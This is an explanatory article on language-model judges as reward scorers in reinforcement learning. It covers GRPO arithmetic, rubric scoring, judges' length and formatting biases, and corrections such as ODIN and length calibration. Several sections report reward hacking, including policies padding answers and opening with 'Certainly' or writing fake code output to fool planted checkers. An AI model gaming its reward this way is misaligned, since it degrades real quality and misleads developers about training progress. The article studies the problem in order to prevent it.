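# Language models as reward scorers in reinforcement learning: reliability, length bias and reasoning before the score

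## How a language model's judgement becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and an optimiser changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In mathematics and programming, the scoring procedure can be a short program that compares the final result with a known solution or runs the code against tests. No such program can score medical advice or creative writing, because many different answers are good and no matching rule captures what makes them good. For these open-ended tasks, developers often use a second language model, called the judge, to score the answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists creative writing, instruction following, healthcare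 and scientific assistance among the uses of this method.

The model being trained is called the policy. Before judges became common, the policy's scores on open-ended tasks usually came from a reward model, a network trained on preference data that outputs one number and no text. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give two reasons to use an alternative: reward models need large volumes of paired comparisons, and they tend to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting. A judge can be an ordinary chat model with a suitable prompt, though some teams train one specially for the job. A judge that writes text before or with its reward is usually called a generative reward model.

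A judge's reliability can mean how often its scores match those of experts or a stronger model on a fixed set of answers, or how good a policy is after being trained with those scores as the reward. High agreement does not guarantee a good policy, because the policy changes in response to the scores and starts to write answers unlike those in the fixed set. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* and found that better judgements did not always produce better policies.

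### One training step

Gunjal and colleagues used a typical set-up. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. For each prompt, such as a medical question, the policy wrote 16 answers, with enough randomness that they differed. The training program put each answer into a template with the question and the scoring instructions, sent it to the judge, and took a number from the reply. The judge's reply affects training only through that number, so any explanation it includes matters only if it changes the score.

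The 16 numbers then go into Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained an additional network, about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO takes the average of the group as its yardstick instead. The advantage of answer *i* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation run over all answers to the same prompt. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer receives the same advantage. The optimiser makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. Two brakes limit the change: a cap on how much any token's shift in probability can count within an update, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Then the next batch of prompts begins.

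Adding two points to every score has no effect on training, because only differences within a group count. If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect either. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the advantages for yes-or-no rewards. If one answer in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the prompt yields no update. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time produces a unanimous group on about two prompts in three, and Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight across a large collection of maths problems. The number of prompts that contribute to training therefore depends on how often a judge gives every answer in a group the same score, which may depend on whether it reasons first.

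### Three ways of scoring

In the simplest format, the judge scores one answer, commonly from 1 to 10, and the program rescales the score to between 0 and 1. The prompt may include a reference answer for comparison.

In the pairwise format, the judge receives two answers and picks the better one. GRPO needs a number for each answer, so the trainer has to convert these outcomes into scores, such as the share of comparisons each answer won. Comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 calls to the judge, while scoring each answer separately takes 16.

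A rubric is a list of written criteria, usually weighted. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and label each one essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9). They phrased pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so that meeting one earns credit. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the important one scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. Zhang and colleagues also allow negative weights for faults and leave them out of the denominator. With their formula, if the pitfall were "contains misinformation"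 with a weight of −0.9, an answer that contained misinformation but met the other three criteria would score (2.0 − 0.9)/2.0, or 0.55.

In a hybrid approach, the judge reads the whole rubric and then gives a single score from 1 to 10. The judge weighs the criteria internally, so nobody can inspect how it weighs them.

### A small bias at full strength

Suppose the policy writes four answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, each worth 6 points out of 10. The judge has a length bias, meaning that it scores longer answers higher even when they are no better. It adds 0.5 points per 100 words. A second judge has a smaller length bias and adds 0.05 points per 100 words.

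| Length | Score at 0.5 points per 100 words | Score at 0.05 points per 100 words | Advantage, either judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 6.5 | 6.05 | −1.34 |
| 200 words | 7.0 | 6.10 | −0.45 |
| 300 words | 7.5 | 6.15 | +0.45 |
| 400 words | 8.0 | 6.20 | +1.34 |

Under the first judge, the scores average 7.25 with a standard deviation of 0.56, so the longest answer, which scores 0.75 above the average, gets 0.75/0.56 = 1.34. Under the second judge, the gap is 0.075 and the standard deviation is 0.056, so the ratio is the same. The size of the length premium cancels because it scales the gap and the standard deviation equally. The answers were equally good, so the update should have been zero, but it pushes towards length as hard as it would have pushed towards a real improvement.

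Implementation details change little. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on which convention for the standard deviation the program uses. Dividing by three instead of four inside the square root changes the values to ±1.16 and ±0.39, again for both judges. Programs also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used 0.0001. With that value, the premium would have to fall to about 0.0001 points per 100 words before the constant halved the signal. Rounding matters more, because a judge that can answer only in whole numbers might give all four answers a 6 under the smaller premium, which would leave no training signal.

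The cancellation also depends on the answers being equally good and the scores being free of noise. If each score includes a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one point, the longest answer's advantage averages about 0.71 under the larger premium and 0.08 under the smaller. Real differences in quality dilute the bias in the same way. If the 100-word answer were one point better than the 400-word answer, it would still score higher under the smaller premium but would score lower under the larger one. A small bias is therefore most dangerous when a policy's answers have become about equally good and the judge scores them finely and consistently.

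One remedy is to leave out the division. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the mean, so a tenfold smaller bias gives a tenfold smaller push. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the change with reward-model scores on tasks without checkable answers, and found that it improved both the quality and the variety of the answers. The smaller push follows from the arithmetic, but the gain in quality is less certain because it was measured by win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, chat benchmarks that themselves rely on a language-model judge.

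### Quality, bias and noise

Wang and colleagues write the judge's score as a sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the amount a judge adds to or subtracts from the score because of features of the answer other than its quality, such as length or flattery. Noise is the remaining error, which varies independently of the answer. Reward hacking means raising the reward without raising the quality it was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues formally define it as a rise in the average bias term during training while average true quality stays level or falls.

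By this definition, a biased judge only makes hacking possible, and hacking is a change in the policy over time. In the example above, a policy whose answers grew from an average of 250 words to 400 without getting better or worse would have hacked the reward. Its average score would rise by 0.75 points under the first judge and by 0.075 under the second. The hacking is harder to notice under the second judge because the reward curve barely moves, even though the early push towards length is equally strong. If quality and bias rise together, the formal condition for hacking isn't met, even though part of the reward gain is still spurious.

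Experimenters cannot directly measure quality on open-ended tasks, so they use a proxy. This is often a reference judge, a stronger model that is not used to compute the reward.

### Why random error and systematic bias act differently

The policy can change only its answers, so it cannot exploit random errors in the judge's scores, which do not depend on those answers. Over many prompts, the effects of these errors on training largely cancel. If a judge accepts 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, at random, good answers still earn more on average, so training still moves towards them, only more slowly. A bias towards a feature such as length pushes the policy in the same direction on every prompt where answers differ in that feature, so its effect accumulates.

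*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors by planting them in an exact checker for decimal sums. With the clean checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Randomly accepting 20% of wrong answers or rejecting 50% of right ones delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Systematic errors did more damage when they rewarded the policy for wrong answers. When the checker accepted every answer containing "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word, and its accuracy stopped improving below the level reached with the clean checker. When the checker accepted every answer containing "python", the policy learned to write code-like text with an invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

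A checker's initial error rate did not predict the training results. A checker that accepted near misses only on one side of the true value made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results. Systematically rejecting some correct answers did comparatively little harm, since a policy can learn to avoid the rejections. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, one model switched to Chinese.

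These were planted rules on arithmetic, and a language model's errors are messier. Yue and Vance come closer to the real case with 814 runs on short factual questions, many of them using language models as judges. They point out that an error can be perfectly repeatable and still have no pattern to learn, which the division into random and systematic errors hides. One of their artificial graders rewarded a fixed but arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After the policy was trained on it, this grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions but only 35–36% on new ones, which is the chance level. The policy had memorised individual errors without learning anything general. By contrast, a grader that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all 8 runs. Yue and Vance argue that a habit of writing in a certain form carries over because form does not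 depend on the question. Answers were limited to 32 tokens, so "long" here means a full sentence rather than a few words.

Noise in the reward can also harm training. In experiments where the policy supplied its own rewards, *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that as noise increased, training first reached a lower level and then collapsed. Rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, cites work in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges at 92% or more improved it. Two judges with the same accuracy can still train very different models, depending on whether their errors share a feature that the policy can produce at will.

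### Four things called "reasoning before the score"

An obvious way to try to make a judge more rigorous is to have it reason before it gives a score, which can mean at least four different procedures. Suppose a parent asks about a fever in a two-month-old baby, and the policy's answer gives sensible advice about fluids but doesn't say that the baby needs a doctor at once.

When asked for a short explanation, a judge model writes a sentence or two, called a critique, before giving its score. For example, it might write that the answer omits the need for urgent care and then give a 4. The critique can influence the score only if it comes first, because a language model writes from left to right.

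A thinking trace is long and has no set form. In it, the judge drafts an assessment, checks it and may reverse it before replying. Models that work this way are called reasoning judges, and they have usually been specifically trained to produce these traces.

A prompt can require the judge to write a numbered list of reasons, such as every fault in the answer, before it gives a score. The score does not have to follow from the list, so the judge can list three serious faults and still give an 8.

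The judge can instead give a verdict on each item of a rubric, such as "no" for "tells the parent to seek urgent care" and "yes" for "gives sound advice on fluids". A program then computes the score from the items' weights. The judge answers narrower questions and no longer has to turn its findings into a score. It need not give reasons for its verdicts.

Real systems combine the four. According to Zhang and colleagues, a common configuration calls the judge once per criterion and asks for a critique followed by true or false. With 16 answers and a rubric of 10 criteria, this takes 160 calls per prompt. A batched version puts all the criteria into one call per answer and needs 16. If an experiment compares the per-criterion configuration with a single score given without a critique, both the critique and the rubric change, so we can't tell which of them caused a difference in the result.

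### Length that comes from the optimiser

Answers can also grow longer under a judge with no length bias, because GRPO in its original form has a length effect of its own. Its objective averages over the tokens of each answer, which divides the answer's advantage by its length. Liu and colleagues explain that this favours brevity among good answers, since short ones are reinforced more strongly per token, while bad answers tend to get longer because long ones are penalised less per token. At an advantage of −1, for example, each token of a 100-token answer carries −0.01 and each token of a 400-token answer only −0.0025.

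The evidence comes from tasks where a rule checks the result, so no judge's preferences are involved. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition maths and found that GRPO kept lengthening answers after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO, which drops the divisions by length and by the spread, limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, found the same asymmetry on an arithmetic puzzle. Wrong answers first shrank and then grew substantially, while right answers grew only slightly. A comparison method that learned only from right answers showed no such gap. The division by the spread may also contribute. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that answers lengthened faster with it than without it, and that the early growth came entirely from the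 negative advantages.

How much of this affects a run depends on the software. *PrAg-PO* (2026) notes that most training libraries now average over all the tokens in a group instead of dividing separately for each answer. If a paper says only "GRPO", readers can't tell which version it used.

In the four-answer example, the two effects partly oppose each other. The length-biased judge gives the 400-word answer an advantage of +1.34, which the original GRPO divides among 400 words, at 0.0034 each. It divides the 100-word answer's −1.34 among only 100 words, at −0.0134 each. The policy is therefore pushed strongly away from the short answer but only weakly towards the long one. Because the optimiser also affects length, longer outputs after training are poor evidence about the judge. Having the judge score fixed answers of equal quality but different lengths isolates its effect, since no optimiser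 is involved. The optimiser's effect can be isolated by training the same policy with the same software on a reward that ignores length.

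## Whether judges pay for length or for content

Longer answers usually cover more, so it is hard to find answers that differ in length but not in quality. Suppose one reply to the parent of the feverish baby gives two warning signs and another gives five. The second is longer and better, and a good judge should score it higher. Over thousands of answers, that judge's scores would rise with length even if it had no length bias, so a correlation between length and score doesn't prove bias. An experimenter has to vary length while keeping content about the same, either by adding words that carry no content or by finding writers who say much the same things at different lengths.

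The finding that judges favour longer answers dates from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of test questions, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) recounts that, besides longer answers, their judges favoured answers in a particular position in the prompt and answers from their own model family. GPT-4's verdicts still agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. Later experiments used newer judges and separated length from content more carefully.

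### Padding and truncation

In *Judging the Judges* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026), Soumik showed five judges pairs of answers to the same question and asked them to choose A, B or tie. The runs date from April to June 2025, so the judges are no longer current models. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer and an expanded version that was supposed to elaborate without adding facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. An unbiased judge should call such a pair a tie, or lean slightly towards the shorter answer.

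Soumik's verbosity score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It runs from −1 to +1, and a judge that always chose the longer answer would score +1. A low score could mean that the judge gives no credit for filler, or that it gives none for extra material of any kind. To tell these apart, Soumik added 25 pairs, each containing a full answer of about 485 words and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer is more complete.

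Each pair in a third set had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. The markdown score works like the verbosity score, and positive values indicate a preference for markdown.

| Judge | Verbosity score | Chose the complete answer over the cut one | Markdown score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
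| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

If Llama never answered "tie", its +0.44 means it chose the longer answer 36 times and the shorter one 14 times. Soumik concludes that Llama and the two Gemini models have a length bias, that GPT-4o is neutral, and that Claude prefers concise answers.

The evidence for Claude's preference is weak. With 50 pairs and no ties, the 95% margin of error around a score near zero is about ±0.28, so Claude's score of −0.12 is compatible with no preference. The scores of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly different from zero, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's is borderline. The scores also depend on the prompt. When Soumik required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26.

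Passing the truncation test is weak evidence that a judge with a high verbosity score rewards completeness, because a judge that simply favored longer answers would also pass it perfectly. The test is more informative for GPT-4o and Claude, because it shows that their low verbosity scores don't come from a general failure to reward completeness.

The longer answers may also not have been padded. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expansion" was shorter than the base answer. Soumik credited each verdict to whichever answer was longer, which is the right way to count length, but in those pairs the longer answer was the original, without the added elaboration. In the other pairs, a reader might reasonably prefer 178 words of explanation to 64, even if the facts are the same. No human annotators judged these pairs, so part of the roughly +0.40 could be a preference that people share.

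### Headings, lists and tone

As a human check, Soumik and a second annotator chose between the two formats on 30 markdown pairs and picked markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the five judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o was close to the humans at 53%. The two annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs, little better than chance, which suggests that neither format was clearly better. Two people are a small sample, but the gap between their 57% and the highest judge's 97% is large.

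The markdown preference was strongest on technical questions. On mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time, whichever answer came first. On creative writing, Claude had no net preference and GPT-4o leaned towards prose, with a score of −0.45. Headings and bullet points may well help a reader follow a technical answer, so the preference is easier to defend there than for a story. Soumik says format had a larger effect than length for every model, but in the table this is true of only four of the five. Llama's verbosity score is slightly higher than its markdown score.

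Both effects were larger than the effect of position. When Soumik showed the judges two identical answers, no judge's net preference for the first or second slot exceeded 0.04. This is an easy test, since a judge can call identical answers a tie. Soumik also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro twice on 400 real MT-Bench pairs, reversing the order the second time and recording any disagreement as a tie. Ties rose from 12 to 54, so the order still changed a fair number of verdicts, even if it didn't consistently favour one slot. The difference between position and formatting matters for a training reward because a policy can't learn to exploit position if the training program shuffles the order, but it can learn to write every answer in markdown.

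Soumik chose the suspected biases in advance. In *Auditing the Judge*, a team from Microsoft and Yonsei University instead derived them from disagreements between people and judges. Their framework first collects cases where a judge's choice conflicts with human preferences and looks for features of the answers that explain the conflict. It then takes cases where the judge and the humans agreed, changes one feature of an answer, and records how often the judge's choice changes. Starting from agreement is a good design because, if the edit doesn't affect the answer's quality, any reversal moves the judge away from the choice that people made.

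The November 2026 preprint drew on 1,830 unanimous mismatches between human and model judgements in five public datasets, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average across the judges, and 39.4% of GPT-4o's. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6% on average, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. In a separate test on held-out cases, changing an answer's length reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

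These figures seem to clash with Soumik's, in which GPT-4o was almost neutral on both length and format. Part of the reason is that the two experiments measure different things. Soumik's score is a net preference, so verdicts that move towards the longer answer cancel those that move towards the shorter one, whereas a reversal rate counts both. A judge could reverse a third of its verdicts when lengths change and still have a net preference of zero.

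The edits also differ, because Soumik's markdown and prose versions had the same content, whereas an editor who turns an answer into a comprehensive list may add points that the original left out. Shortening an answer can remove something it needed, and a changed verdict is then justified. Some verdicts on close pairs would also flip after a neutral paraphrase or on a second run, so only the reversals beyond that background rate are evidence of bias. The 39.4% and 36.6% are therefore better read as upper limits on how often presentation alone changed GPT-4o's verdict.

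*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested twelve biases, including length, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 was also susceptible.

Presentation can also outweigh accuracy. *Faithful or Fabricated?* cites work by Wu and Aji in which judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising the writing. Soumik's tests included 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficially appealing features. With a plain prompt, the judges' accuracy ranged from 66.5% for Llama to 83.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judges may sometimes prefer longer answers for their useful extra content, but that can't explain these errors, because the superficially appealing answer is worse by design.

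### A strong correlation and no premium

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, argues that a judge with a proper marking scheme doesn't reward length. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which gave six sets of answers. The same six configurations then marked every answer three times against a rubric, which included the official answer where the examining board had published one. They also marked a blank answer sheet, which always scored zero, and a sheet of official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks.

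Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher. Lin concludes that this is because they tend to cover more of what the rubric asks for, and that the judges reward this coverage, not the length. The median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for each judge, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. But Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230, and the two models' average scores were almost the same, at 0.868 and 0.875 of full marks. Luna's scores also rose from 0.790 at low effort to 0.934 at high effort, with hardly any change in length.

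The comparison does rule out a judge for which length swamps everything else, because the best set of answers was one of the short ones. It is weaker evidence that the premium is zero. Lin never varied the length of an answer while keeping its content fixed, so length is inseparable from the model that wrote the answer. The gap between the two averages is really the sum of two unknowns:

score gap = difference in quality + premium for length

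If Sonnet's and Luna's answers were equally good, a gap near zero would mean that the judges gave no extra credit for length. The gap would also be near zero if Luna's answers were better by 0.05 and the judges added 0.05 for Sonnet's extra 290 characters. A quality difference of that size is quite possible, since changing Luna's reasoning effort moved its scores by 0.143. No human marked the answers, so there is no independent check on whether the two models were equally good.

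The sample is also small. With 24 questions, scoring zero instead of full marks on one question would lower a model's average by 0.042, six times the observed gap between Luna and Sonnet. And two models provide, in effect, only one comparison between a long style and a short one.

The two findings are also somewhat at odds. When Sonnet wrote the three longest of the six answers to a question, only 4 of the 17.5 units of squared variation in the length ranks lie within the two models, and the rest lies between them. If Sonnet's answers ranked no higher than Luna's for score, the correlation for that question could be at most √(4/17.5), or 0.48. Medians of 0.60 and above therefore imply that on at least half of such questions the judges ranked Sonnet's longer answers higher on average. The average scores would then be equal because Sonnet lost by larger amounts on a minority of questions. This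 doesn't prove a length premium, since the longer answers may have deserved to win, but it makes the equal averages less reassuring.

The blank sheet could explain the correlation more simply, because it is both the shortest answer and the lowest-scoring one. Six answers with the same score and one blank give a rank correlation of 0.61, even though length is unrelated to score among the six. In that case the correlation would be largely an artefact, and Lin's theory of coverage would not be needed to explain it.

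Even if Lin is right about these examinations, the result may not extend to the judges that developers use for training. The judges' consistency depended mostly on having the official answer. When Lin removed both it and the criteria, the judges agreed with each other less and gave scores that were 0.074 higher. Medical advice and creative writing seldom come with an official answer. The answers being marked were also short, at a few hundred Chinese characters, whereas chat models often write several times as much. A direct test would be to pad some of these answers without adding content and have the same judges mark both versions against the same rubric.

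### A fixed charge per character

OpenAI subtracts points for length on its medical benchmarks. In HealthBench Professional, a judge checks each answer to a clinician's request against criteria that physicians wrote for that case. OpenAI explains in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) that long answers have "more opportunities to satisfy positive rubric criteria", and that a developer can use length to raise scores without making the model safer or more useful. It adds that unnecessarily long answers can be less useful to patients and clinicians.

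This differs from the problem Soumik measured. Even if a judge checked every criterion correctly, the total score would tend to rise with length, because an answer that mentions more things will match more criteria. The bias, if it is one, then comes from adding up the criteria, not from the judge's verdicts.

OpenAI estimated the size of the effect by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and fitting a straight line to the results. With the score *s* on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula for HealthBench Professional is

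adjusted score = s − c × (characters − 2,000), with c = 0.0000294

The formula leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged. A 4,400-character answer is 2,400 characters over, so it loses 2,400 × 0.0000294 = 0.0706, or about 7 points out of 100. The same rule adds 5.3 points to a 200-character answer and, applied literally, would add 5.9 points to a blank one.

The length penalty varies widely between benchmarks. It is 1.47 points per 500 characters on HealthBench Professional, 2.99 on the original HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. The last figure is small partly because models already score about 95 on that benchmark, leaving little room to improve. The reward for length evidently isn't fixed for a given judge, so a single correction could not remove it everywhere.

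On HealthBench Professional, the length adjustment made little difference to OpenAI's own comparison. It lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 56.6 to 54.0, for answers averaging 2,894 characters, but Sol led the older GPT-5.5 Instant by nearly 16 points either way. On the original HealthBench, the adjustment raised Sol's lead from 1.2 points to 3.6, so two-thirds of the reported improvement came from shorter answers. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna trailed GPT-5.5 Instant by 50.7 to 50.9 before the adjustment and led by 53.3 to 51.4 after it, so OpenAI's statement that Luna improved on every evaluation is true only of the adjusted scores.

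Other benchmark developers have started to use the adjusted score. *InclusionMed* (2026), a benchmark for inclusive healthcare, reports it for HealthBench Professional on the grounds that length can influence automated evaluation.

The main objection to the formula is that it penalizes useful text and filler equally. OpenAI accepts that a longer answer may be better when it adds valuable information. On HealthBench Professional, extra text lowers the score unless it adds at least 2.94 points per 1,000 characters. Suppose a clinician asks about a prescription and the model adds 600 characters on a drug interaction, which brings a penalty of 1.8 points. If the rubric has a 5-point criterion for the interaction, the score still rises by 3.2 points. If the criterion is worth only 1 point, the score falls by 0.8, even though the physicians who wrote the rubric wanted the information. If they didn't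 think to list the interaction, the score falls by the full 1.8, however much the warning matters to the patient.

The 2,000-character baseline is also the same for every request. A detailed discharge summary may need twice that length, while a question about a single dose may need a tenth of it. Comparing two models on the same requests cancels much of this unfairness, because both get the same long and short tasks. The unfairness remains if one model gives more thorough answers than the other on the tasks that call for them.

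Raising a model's verbosity setting adds some real content along with the padding, and a line fitted to the total scores can't separate the two, so the length adjustment, which subtracts that line's slope, also removes part of the credit for real content. The slope also reflects how OpenAI's models use extra words. A model that has learned to meet more criteria per character, as can happen when developers train on rubrics, will keep some of the advantage it gets from writing more after the adjustment.

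## Taking length out of the reward

OpenAI applies its length adjustment to finished answers. Correcting a training reward is harder because the policy may learn to get around the correction. Most published corrections are for reward models, though at least one also works on a judge's verdicts.

### How reward models came to favour length

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt to score the preferred answer above the rejected one. If the preferred answer is usually the longer one, the model can get many pairs right by scoring length, which is much easier to detect than accuracy or usefulness.

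In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this in three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, votes on a technical question-and-answer site decided which answer was better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one under a prompt designed to make it worse. They trained a reward model on each dataset, then used it to train policies with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO.

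| Dataset | Preferred answer was longer | Correlation of reward with length | Average output before and after training | Share of reward gain left at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% |

For the last column, Singhal and colleagues sorted outputs by length into 20-token bins and compared the rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, reward barely rose among outputs of similar length, so nearly all of the policy's higher reward came from writing more.

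Surprisingly, a lean of only 56 to 44 towards longer answers in the data produced a correlation of 0.72 between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training and found that the reward models stayed close to even odds on most of them. The models became confident mostly on pairs that length alone would get right, and their confident mistakes also favoured the longer answer. A mild imbalance in length can apparently dominate the reward when the model can't easily learn much else from the data.

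Balancing the data did not reliably help. When the team discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, the WebGPT reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing did help on Stack, where the policy wrote shorter answers than before training and beat the standard policy in 57% of comparisons.

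Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded the policy for approaching a target length. On WebGPT this policy beat the untrained one in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. Language models judged these comparisons, so their own length bias may have contributed to the results. It can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT the length-trained policy averaged only 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight untrained outputs gave 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model prevented repetitive padding, so the policy reached the target length by writing more descriptively.

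An early remedy was to have a second reward model absorb the length signal. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a large and a small reward model together, so that their combined output had to predict the preferences. Noise in the small model's input blurred the meaning of the text, which was supposed to leave that model little except length to learn from. They then discarded the small model and used only the large one to train the language model. In the best of three cases, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24, and in the other two the drop was 0.04 or less. The method does not ensure that the small model absorbs all of the length signal.

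### A second output that absorbs length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, made the division explicit. An ordinary reward model is a language model with one extra layer, called a head, that turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. ODIN has two heads on the same language model, one for quality (*q*) and one for length (*l*). Three terms in the training loss shape them:

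1. The sum *q* + *l* must be higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. This is the usual preference training, applied to the two heads together.
2. The correlation of *l* with the number of tokens should be as high as possible, and that of *q* as close to zero as possible.
3. The weights of the two heads should be orthogonal, meaning that they read different directions in the internal representation.

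Because *l* already accounts for the preferences that length can explain, *q* is less likely to track length. The team then drops *l* and trains the policy on *q* alone.

On held-out pairs, Kendall's rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Chen and colleagues then trained a seven-billion-parameter policy with two reinforcement-learning methods. At equal output length, GPT-4 rated the policies trained with ODIN above those trained with an ordinary reward model, except among very short outputs. Eight students who compared outputs of similar length also preferred those from the policies trained with ODIN.

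ODIN's reward has a correlation near zero with length, but ODIN still favors longer answers more than people do. It agreed with people 82.4% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one, up from 39.3% for the ordinary reward model. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of these pairs, so ODIN must have chosen it in about 73% of them, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. ODIN therefore removed less than half of the excess over the human rate.

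Both results can hold because the correlation pools answers to different prompts. Suppose difficult questions get longer answers and lower scores, but among answers to the same question, longer ones score higher. These two patterns can cancel, giving a pooled correlation of zero. GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, so training depends on the pattern within each prompt, which a pooled correlation can hide.

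### Subtracting the average for that length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model alone and correct its scores afterwards. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias, they take a large set of scored answers and average the scores of those with similar lengths. For answers *x*₁ and *x*₂, the corrected difference is

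corrected difference = [r(x₁) − r(x₂)] − [m(x₁) − m(x₂)]

where r is the original score and m(x) is the average score of all answers whose length is within a distance *d* of x's. This is the same as subtracting from each answer the average for its length and then comparing what remains.

Suppose a 400-word answer to the parent of the feverish baby scores 6.6 and a 100-word answer scores 5.8. In the reference set, answers of about 400 words average 6.5 and answers of about 100 words average 5.0. The longer answer leads by 0.8 before correction. Subtracting the difference between the two averages changes that lead to 0.8 − (6.5 − 5.0) = −0.7, so the shorter answer wins. It scored 0.8 above the average for its length, while the longer answer scored only 0.1 above.

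The distance *d* is hard to choose because a narrow window contains too few answers for a stable average, while a wide one mixes answers with different amounts of bias. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer a version that fits a straight line to the scores of answers near each length, giving more weight to those closest in length. Correcting 300,000 scores this way takes 30 seconds on one processor.

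Across 33 reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A variant that subtracts a fixed penalty per character before calibrating raised accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners, by an average of 3.11 points. Applied to GPT-4's pairwise verdicts, the method produced a ranking of chat models that matched human votes about as well as the ranking from AlpacaEval's own length-controlled method. Counting headings, lists and bold text instead of characters improved the reward models' accuracy by nearly two points.

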